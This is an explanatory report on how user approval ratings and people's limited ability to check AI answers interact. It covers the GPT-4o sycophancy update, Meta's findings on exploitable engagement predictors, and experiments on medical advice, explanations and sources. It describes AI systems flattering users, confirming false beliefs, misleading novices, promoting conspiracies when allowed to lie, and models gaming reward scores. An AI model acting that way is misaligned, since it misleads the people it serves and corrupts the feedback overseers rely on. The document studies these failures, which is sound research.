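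Cao and Huang's system addresses this by asking the user one or two questions before answering, such as how they would approach part of the problem. This made its estimates nearly three times as accurate. The users in these tests were language models that the researchers had given different amounts of the relevant knowledge. Real people might be less patient with questions before they get an answer.

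### How people check

Someone who can't judge an answer on their own may still look it up. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of this in 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each with its assistant Claude, from one week in January 2026.

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

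One explanation Anthropic offers is that people stop questioning work that looks finished. Another is that they check it elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. If they do check elsewhere, the logs may record the least checking for labour-saving queries, even though those are often the easiest to check. A programmer whose tests pass, for example, has no reason to tell the assistant.

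Interviews can capture what people do outside the chat. For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, an AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses on using AI. Of these, 51% described checking Claude's work against something external, such as source documents, tests, their own data or another person. One participant watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice.

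Among the 62 participants who named something that made checking difficult, the most common answer was not knowing the subject well enough. Anthropic had expected lack of time to come first. The result supports the view that people often lack knowledge and not just time, but the sample is biased toward it. People who are short of time are unlikely to volunteer for an unpaid interview, and most of those who answered the survey questions used AI every day.

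On a five-point scale, participants rated their confidence at 3.9 for knowing when to check an answer, 3.7 for judging whether it was correct, and 3.5 for judging whether it was complete. It makes sense that completeness scored lowest, because users can look up a statement in the answer but not one that was left out.

Eighteen participants described an error they had missed at first, and half of them said it changed how they work. For example, some now make Claude quote its source before it gives a recommendation. These accounts include only errors that participants eventually discovered.

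None of this shows how often ordinary users check AI answers. Anthropic says the interviews don't support estimates beyond the people who took part, and the conversation logs leave out checks people make elsewhere or in their heads.

### Which answers people approve of

National Review quotes the study behind the 49% figure for Asking as finding that Asking messages got higher satisfaction ratings than other kinds, both from a classifier and from users' own feedback. Asking was also growing faster than Doing.

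Users therefore seem happiest with the kind of reply they are often least able to check. Assistants may be better at answering questions than at carrying out tasks. But a failed task is also easier to notice than a false statement, and users don't lower their ratings for errors they miss. Satisfaction ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that users approve of replies that mislead them. Claude models graded conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The potential to distort beliefs counts as moderate if, for example, the assistant supports a questionable belief, and as severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information. Of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs, a higher share than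 for value judgements or actions.

The researchers separately examined a year of user-rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a test on artificial prompts, a preference model (also called a reward model) sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher, even though Anthropic had trained it to reward honesty as well as helpfulness.

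But the users' ignorance doesn't explain all of this. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to agree with what the user already thought, and the most common subject was what other people think or feel. Someone who asks whether their partner is a narcissist knows far more about the partner than the assistant does. They may click thumbs-up because they wanted agreement, and knowing more about the subject wouldn't necessarily change that. The classifier graded the potential for harm, so its grades don't show how many people came away believing something false.

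### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

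By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

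OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings. The company said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. The ratings therefore likely contributed, but we can't tell how much.

#### What the tests missed

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The results on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with that of people using the old one. The users who had the new model seemed to like it.

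Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company chose to go by users' approval rather than the testers' impressions.

The A/B test was poor protection against this failure. It measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used the product. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well on a test that counts them. The testers' judgement was vaguer, but it didn't come from this user feedback.

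Once everyone had the update, user feedback helped OpenAI find the problem that the small trial had missed. OpenAI monitored this feedback and other internal signals for the two days after the release. People can easily notice flattery whatever they know about the subject. If the update had instead made ChatGPT worse at applying the rule about coated aspirin, few users would have known to report it.

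#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or unreliability, even if it could only measure them indirectly and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try certain models early.

OpenAI also planned to change how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. This could help with flattery, which people may enjoy at first and tire of later. It would help less with errors that users never discover, because they could stay satisfied with a false answer for years. OpenAI did not say in either account that it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

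### Why Meta didn't optimise for the thumbs-up

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters for people to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tried to learn from users' thumbs ratings of its replies. Many of these users want company or entertainment, so most replies are neither right nor wrong. The study is therefore a poor test of whether users catch errors, but it is useful for seeing what else affects their ratings.

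Meta's main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices between replies. Meta also trained models on real conversations to predict how likely a user was to continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write a comment.

In a small study, predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation both tracked the preference model closely. They gave similar results when Meta compared versions of its chat model, and their scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12. But Nie and colleagues concluded that such predictions were unsuitable for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning. A score can rank existing models well and still be easy to exploit once a model is trained to raise it. Nie and colleagues found four biases that could make these predictions exploitable.

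Users often didn't react when the character asked a clarifying question, and clicked thumbs-up only later, when they got the final, concrete answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions. An expert might well wait for the answer too, so this has little to do with ignorance, but it especially harms people who don't know which facts matter. Someone who takes aspirin and asks about ibuprofen needs the assistant to ask whether the aspirin is coated, and a model that optimised for the predicted click would learn to skip that question.

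**Ending bias.** People tended to click at the end of a conversation, when they and the character were thanking each other or saying goodnight, so the predictor learned to associate such pleasantries with approval. This bias, too, comes from when people click rather than what they know. Nie and colleagues say it reproduces the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. If so, some of that sycophancy may have arisen even where users didn't especially want flattery, because they happened to click on a flattering message. OpenAI's accounts don't mention this mechanism, so applying it to GPT-4o remains a guess.

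The balance of positive and negative reactions varied a lot between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model that predicts these reactions can do well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring how good the reply is. It then gives every reply to the same message roughly the same score, which hardly helps in choosing between them. The variation in reactions could come partly from users missing errors. If they catch most errors in code but few in medical advice, medical conversations will get better ratings even if the assistant is equally accurate in both. In Meta's product, differences in what people enjoy seem a more likely cause.

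The predictor relied too much on how pleased the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Someone who is already enjoying the conversation may click thumbs-up on a mediocre reply, however much they know.

These biases would therefore mostly remain even if every user were an expert. The uneven ratios and the reliance on earlier mood are partly faults of the predictor, so better modelling could reduce them. But a better predictor would not reduce errors that users can't see, because it would only predict more accurately that users will approve of answers containing them.

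#### What Meta did instead

Meta used predicted thumbs-up and continuation only as extra scores in rejection sampling, a way of selecting examples for training. The main steps are as follows:

1. Take messages from recent conversations with users.
2. Have one of several models write a number of replies to each.
3. Score the replies and pick the best one.
4. Keep it if its score is above a threshold, and train the next model to imitate the replies that remain.

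A biased score can do less damage when it is used only to choose among replies written by existing models, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing the model towards whatever raises the score. Choosing among replies still lets in some bias, especially over several rounds, but more slowly.

Version 12 had recently given Meta a reason to be cautious. On users' conversations, Meta's reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the 50% to 65% normal for successful versions. On internal conversations, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test with real users, version 12 barely changed how widely people engaged (+0.05%), and those who did engage did so 2.9% less. Its heavy use of emojis had also become obvious.

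Afterwards, Meta treated a win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%. That reward model had learned from annotators' preferences, so users' thumbs ratings didn't cause this failure. The failure shows that even a carefully built score becomes unreliable if training optimises too hard for it, and Meta considered the predictions of user behaviour noisier than that score.

Meta could discover the failure because it wanted engagement and could measure it directly. A company that wants its assistant to give correct medical advice has no direct measure of correctness in its logs. If version 12 had been a medical assistant, a rise in engagement could have come from better advice or from more convincing errors.

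### Signals that need less knowledge

Predicting whether a user will continue the conversation doesn't require the user to judge anything, and Meta found this signal reliable enough for rejection sampling. But it suits a product whose purpose is conversation. Someone who gets a clear answer about their tablets may leave at once, while someone who gets a confusing one has to ask again. Treating continuation as a sign of quality would therefore reward the confusing answer.

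Later events can reveal an error that the user couldn't see at the time. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a user had acted on a false belief, or had sent a message the assistant wrote and then regretted it. They found that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret taking an assistant's advice may never go back and tell it. The researchers used these signs to measure harm and didn't train on them. As a training signal, they would be rare and would exclude users who never find out what went wrong.

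Thumbs-down clicks may be more informative than thumbs-up ones. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is also an assumption of the approval formula. A developer could send the replies that got a thumbs-down to specialists without assuming that all the others were right. This would find errors that only some users notice, such as a mistake in a common drug rule that the occasional pharmacist reports, but not errors that nobody notices.

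Contradictions can expose an error to someone who doesn't know the answer. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people on Reddit's ChatGPT forum say they notice sycophancy, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users tested ChatGPT on things they already knew. One deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported every one. Others compared its answers with those of other assistants, or noticed that it changed its position when they framed a question differently.

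If an assistant says that two medicines are safe together when the user sounds hopeful, and unsafe when the user sounds worried, at least one of those answers must be wrong. The user doesn't need to know any pharmacology to see that, and a developer could run the same check on a large scale. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would pass this check. The Reddit posts come from people who had noticed something, so they don't show how many users would think of trying it.

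Developers could also give more weight to feedback from people who know the subject. In the earlier example of a plain and a persuasive style, the plain style won only if experts supplied more than about 58% of the feedback. If 6.8% of users are proficient or expert, as in the Copilot sample, and everyone clicks equally often, each of their clicks would have to count about 19 times as much as anyone else's to reach that share.

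With weights that large, mistakes about who is an expert matter a great deal. If a classifier recognised every real expert but also mistook 5% of the other users for experts, the misclassified users would make up about 40% of those given extra weight. The exam study suggests that some of them would be novices who had pasted in a question full of jargon. Cao and Huang propose asking users a question or two about the subject, which might keep many of them out, but they tested their system on simulated users and didn't use it to weight feedback.

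## Experiments with lay users who rely on AI answers

Companies' records rarely show whether an answer was right. In an experiment, researchers can establish the right answer in advance, count how many people reach it, and examine where the others went wrong.

### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help people work out what might be wrong with them and where to go for help. The 1,298 participants were adults in the UK, who took part between August and October 2024. The trial went like this:

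1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, out of five that ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance.
2. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. The researchers combined their lists.
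3. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home.
4. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios. They chose a course of action and named all the conditions they thought relevant.

Each group gave 600 answers. An answer about conditions counted as right if at least one of them was on the doctors' list.

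Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Guessing would have been right about the course of action 20% of the time.

The control group did about as well at choosing a course of action and better at naming relevant conditions. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means they named one in a little under half of their answers.

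In the trial described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, people with and without a language model chose the right course of action about equally often, and both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The trial therefore doesn't show that asking a model about symptoms leads to worse decisions than looking them up. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, warns that asking a model can be dangerous, which may well be true.

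### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions each model had mentioned to find out why people did so much worse than the models alone.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

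On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. So about 26 percentage points were lost because the model never suggested a relevant condition, and at least 34 more because the model suggested one but participants left it out of their answers.

Some of the 26 points were lost because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, but the other nine never did. People often don't know which symptoms matter. Leaving them out isn't a failure to check the AI's answer, because these users hadn't received one yet.

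The models also made mistakes. Two users described nearly identical symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two conversations, the model started with a correct reply and then added wrong suggestions as the user gave more details. In two others, it based its reply on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem.

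Only the 34-point loss is a failure to audit. In about half of the conversations where the model named a relevant condition, the participant didn't include one in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were right, which is only slightly better than they would have done by picking from the model's suggestions at random.

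Participants could not tell which of the model's suggestions to keep and discarded many good ones, so this was not overreliance. Because an answer needed only one correct condition, participants who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have scored about 69%, twice their actual score.

Some participants seem to have judged the model by its manner instead. One said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another took a better approach, apparently holding back some information on purpose and then using it to test the conditions the model suggested.

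It is also unclear how much of this comes from a lack of medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. If doctors also fail to use the model's correct answers, a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

### Would newer models help?

The three models date from 2024 and are far behind today's best models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people would get better results with them.

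A better model could reduce the early losses by asking about missing symptoms and making fewer mistakes, and the later ones by giving one clear answer instead of a list of good and bad suggestions. Someone who simply followed its advice would usually do well, but would be no better at noticing when it was wrong.

Tests without human users can't settle this. One earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the study had forced the model to choose one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. They tested five newer models on 17 scenarios, using both an exam format and messages written as a patient might write them. Such messages are closer to real use, but a researcher writing them knows which symptoms to include.

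Using a second model to play the patient doesn't solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their performance on a scenario also didn't predict how well people named conditions for it. This is a reason for caution about Cao and Huang's results, which also came from simulated users.

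### What to compare an AI answer with

Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. For someone at home with symptoms, this comparison matters most because they would probably do the same without AI. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people and found that 98% used search engines for health information, while 21% used chatbots.

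A comparison with a doctor matters more for someone who might ask an assistant instead of making an appointment. The trial makes this comparison indirectly, since doctors decided which answers were right, and participants disagreed with them more than half the time about what to do. Someone with no other source would want to know whether the assistant is better than their own guess. The trial didn't test this, because no group had to answer without help.

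These comparisons measure whether people are better off with AI, but not how well they check its answers. To measure checking, researchers have to show people both right and wrong answers and see whether people treat the two differently.

### Who checks, and when

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six obscure factual questions. One asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people (a tigress from Champawat). A chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, chosen at random. Participants could question the chatbot, click a button to search the web, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

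People had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. After adjusting for other factors, the odds that they agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right.

But they didn't choose what to look up on that basis. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look, and people were somewhat more likely to look if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Their judgment of difficulty was a poor guide, as it also led them to reject right answers.

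Looking at more web pages was not associated with better answers, but this is weak evidence about web searches in general. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results.

Participants who said they knew the topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. This seems to conflict with the idea that people miss errors because they know too little. However, the researchers measured self-reported familiarity rather than knowledge, and earlier research suggests that the two are only loosely related. A little familiarity might be enough to make a wrong answer sound plausible. Participants who said they knew more about AI and chatbots were more likely to get the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

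The people in this experiment probably checked more than they would at home, since they had a search button and earned a little extra for right answers. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, only 12 of the 63 people who used chatbots for health information said they cross-checked it. But only 30 followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites, so some who didn't check may have ignored the advice.

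Coming across AI errors may teach people to check. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had encountered AI-invented citations several times rated how often they verified citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But the cause could also run the other way, because students who check more citations will find more fake ones. Law students also learn how to look up a case, which a tenant with a question about a lease may not know how to do.

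### Friendly wrong answers

How an assistant talks can affect whether people believe it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 adults that they were testing a new health assistant, which then gave them false information. It claimed, for example, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry's report for Penn State University, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026).

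The researchers scripted the dialogue in advance, according to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век. In the more conversational version, the assistant greeted people, made small talk, referred back to what they had said and displayed its replies letter by letter. People who got this version were less inclined to see the assistant as mechanical and unfeeling, which was associated with more trust in it. The friendly style seems to have made them less wary, though they didn't consider the assistant more accurate or objective.

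Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the claims. Checking lowered the claims' credibility, but when it was optional, only 61 of 122 people checked. Every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether the friendly style makes people worse at telling true from false or just more trusting of everything.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot was right half the time. About half the participants got a warm version, which had the same factual content as the neutral version but opened its replies with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with the warm version were about twice as high as with the neutral one. Warmth seemed to have a similar effect when the chatbot was right, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems more likely to have increased agreement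 in general than to have made people more susceptible to false answers in particular.

Warmth didn't significantly reduce how many questions people answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one.

### An assistant that agrees with a beginner's mistakes

People often tell an assistant what they think the answer is. If they are wrong and the assistant agrees, they have little reason to doubt the reply because it fits what they already believe.

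In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student was asked to fix two programs, one with each of two assistants. The programs trained models to predict people's income or the quality of wine, and the researchers had planted four errors in each, such as failing to correct for badly unbalanced data.

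Both assistants ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, identified any misconceptions in a student's message and passed them to the assistant. The researchers instructed one assistant to be sycophantic. The other had no such instruction, so it tended to correct the misconceptions. Before using either, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. They then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve it.

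Students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the original program's performance and its performance with all four errors fixed when they worked with the less sycophantic assistant, and 5% when they worked with the sycophantic one. Results varied widely, and the 5% was not statistically distinguishable from no improvement.

The students brought similar misconceptions to both assistants and relied on both about equally, but they spent more of their time following bad advice when they used the sycophantic one. One student asked a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm it, and spent several exchanges trying to get that code to run. The student later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

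Only 7 of the 24 noticed a difference related to sycophancy, such as one assistant agreeing more or offering fewer alternatives. Another 5 noticed some other difference, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed none.

Unlike the person asking about ibuprofen, these students could measure the result by running the program and seeing its scores. They reported more improvement with the less sycophantic assistant. But some who did worse with the more sycophantic one blamed themselves, for example for asking uninformed questions. They could tell from a disappointing score that something was wrong, but not that the assistant was misleading them.

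The experiment exaggerates the problem in some ways. The researchers deliberately made one assistant sycophantic and encouraged students to start from their own hypotheses. In pilot studies, when people just asked what was wrong with the code, the two assistants behaved much alike. So a beginner may get better help from a sycophantic assistant by admitting to having no idea than by offering a wrong guess. Students who frequently used chatbots also seemed less affected, at least in how confident they were in correct and incorrect beliefs.

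Correcting people doesn't always work. One student told the less sycophantic assistant that overfitting (fitting the training data too closely) wasn't the problem. The assistant correctly said it was, but the student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the assistant unreliable because of the correction.

### Does approval follow accuracy?

User ratings could still be useful for training if users rated accurate assistants higher, even if they missed many individual errors. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one strongly so, and gave the fourth no special instructions.

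On ordinary knowledge questions, all four versions were right 53% to 54% of the time. But when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the version told to be accurate ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

Two hundred people then each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the most accurate version lowest. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with the default's 4.26.

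The ratings did not differ significantly between the default version and the two sycophantic ones, although the default was far more accurate than the strongly sycophantic one. A developer who relied on these ratings would have rejected the best version and had little basis for choosing among the rest.

But Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so participants weren't rewarding errors. The instructions changed both the assistant's tone and how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked being contradicted, or only the way the assistant did it. If they disliked only the tone, a developer might be able to fix the problem without making the assistant less accurate.

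*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because its participants rated the conversations that misled them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

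Both kinds of conversation changed people's beliefs substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it, and those who talked to it ended up trusting AI more. Hearing evidence for a plot may just be more interesting than hearing that there wasn't one. A company that trained on these ratings would still have been rewarding the misleading conversations.

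Debunking was more effective in other respects. It produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Debunking also improved the mock social media posts that people wrote afterwards, while promoting a conspiracy had little effect on them. When the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate information, it was much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

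### When people gain from answers they can't check

Someone who can't detect any of an assistant's errors can still benefit from using it. Suppose a novice would get 40% of questions right alone, and the assistant gets 85% right. By accepting every answer, the novice would also get 85% right. An expert who would get 90% right alone would drop to 85% by doing the same. So the people least able to check an assistant can also gain the most from it.

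Several of the experiments above could not have found such a gain, because the researchers made the assistant wrong half the time or more. These experiments can show how people respond to errors, but not whether people are better off overall.

The other experiments show some signs of gains. Students who used the less sycophantic assistant achieved about half of the possible improvement in 15 minutes or less. But that assistant had the unusual advantage of notes from a model that had the solutions, and no comparison group worked without AI.

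Naveed and Fain also ran a writing study, in which 198 people drafted emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a 5-point scale, and their final quality was similar whichever version people used. Sycophancy apparently did little harm, perhaps because the emails were easy to write and people can partly judge for themselves whether an email reads better. This study had no group without AI either, so the improvement might have come just from going over the emails again.

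Yazan and colleagues review earlier trials that did compare chatbots with other sources. In these trials, chatbots saved effort more often than they improved accuracy. People who used a chatbot to choose among several options visited fewer websites than those who used Google, and chose about as well. In another trial, people checked claims faster with a chatbot than by reading Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but they did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

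Across 24 search tasks, people felt more successful with Bing Chat than with Bing's ordinary search, but they were not more successful. In an experiment with medical questions, people with access to AI looked things up less and got fewer answers right than people without it, even though both groups could use the web.

Saving time without losing accuracy is still a benefit, especially for someone who would otherwise have given up. But average accuracy doesn't show which answers are wrong, and a novice may be unable to tell whether the assistant handles their kind of question well.

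John and colleagues gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, 60 cases in Indian contract law. It got all 20 right in two areas of settled law, but only 7 of 10 in an area where Parliament had changed the rules in 2018. In four of the 60 cases, it gave a wrong verdict while rating its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, though the researchers had told it to rule as a senior judge, which may have made it sound more confident. A lawyer would know that the rules had changed and could check that point first, but a client who didn't know would have no reason to trust an answer about the new rules less than one about settled law.

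## Experiments on explanations, sources and other aids to checking

An assistant could try to give such a client a way to check its answer, for example by explaining the answer or linking to its sources. Researchers have tested whether this helps people reject wrong answers or just makes every answer more convincing.

### When an explanation helps

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, gave 200 people short biographies and asked them to choose each person's profession from teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. A simple AI classifier suggested an answer. About half of the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that counted most for and against the AI's choice.

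The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they chose without the AI. A biography scored 0 if everyone picked the same profession and 1 if people agreed no more than they would by guessing at random. One where 60% agreed scored 0.5. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Participants saw some of these mixed with biographies the AI got right, so that the AI was right about 74% of the time.

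People accepted more wrong suggestions as the biographies got harder. On the easy ones, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted more.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. When the researchers counted correct professions instead, the highlights stopped helping on the hardest biographies but did no clear harm, and the change with difficulty wasn't statistically significant. The hardest biography scored only 0.66. The highlights also showed what had influenced the AI, whereas a chatbot's explanation usually gives reasons to think the answer is right.

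Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from Wang and Yin. In that earlier study, this kind of explanation helped people rely on the AI more appropriately in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew less about.

The likely reason is the effort that checking takes. Someone who gets an answer can accept it, check it or work the problem out themselves. If checking takes as much work as solving the problem, the explanation saves them no effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes and found that, when the mazes were difficult, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI if they made its answer easy to verify. Following a proposed route to see whether it hits a wall is quicker than finding a route.

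Highlighted words can also help a reader spot the AI's mistake when a biography is easy. If the AI calls a surgeon a teacher because the text mentions students, a reader can see the mistake at once. But if the reader can't tell whether the person is a surgeon or a physician, highlighting the word "patients" doesn't show which is right.

For a novice, solving the problem may be impossible, so it isn't enough for a check to cost less than that. The check also has to be worth the time it takes. Suppose someone thinks an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that acting on a wrong answer would cost them an hour. If checking catches half of the errors, it saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes on average, so a two-minute check isn't worthwhile. If they can't follow the explanation, they catch nothing and any time spent on it is wasted. (These numbers are only an illustration, and few people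 would calculate like this.)

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. Its first answer was right in 34 attempts, and participants disagreed with it in only one.

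The participants then tried the same questions again, with suggested follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step" and "I think you are wrong. Try again". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so the follow-up prompts seem to have made people more confident without making them much more accurate.

Sources looked more useful. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant believed it until they checked the sources.

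Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people to separate these effects. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its replies came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

| What the reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
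|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With no aid, people agreed more often with the wrong answers. This is probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. People detected 21.8% of the wrong answers without any aid, 17.2% with an explanation and 31.8% with sources alone. Even with sources alone, they accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

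Whether sources or explanations help people answer more questions correctly depends on how accurate the assistant is. Theta was wrong half the time, and people got 52.6% of questions right with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have got 69.2% right with sources and 72.1% with explanations. The two aids would have done equally well if Theta had been right about 75% of the time. At 90% accuracy, though, people would have got more questions right by accepting every answer than by using either aid.

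Explanations also raised people's ratings of how well Theta justified its answer, both when the answer was right (from 2.6 to 5.5 on a 7-point scale) and when it was wrong (from 2.8 to 5.5). People also became much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. A developer who trained an assistant on ratings like these would teach it to give explanations whether or not they were true.

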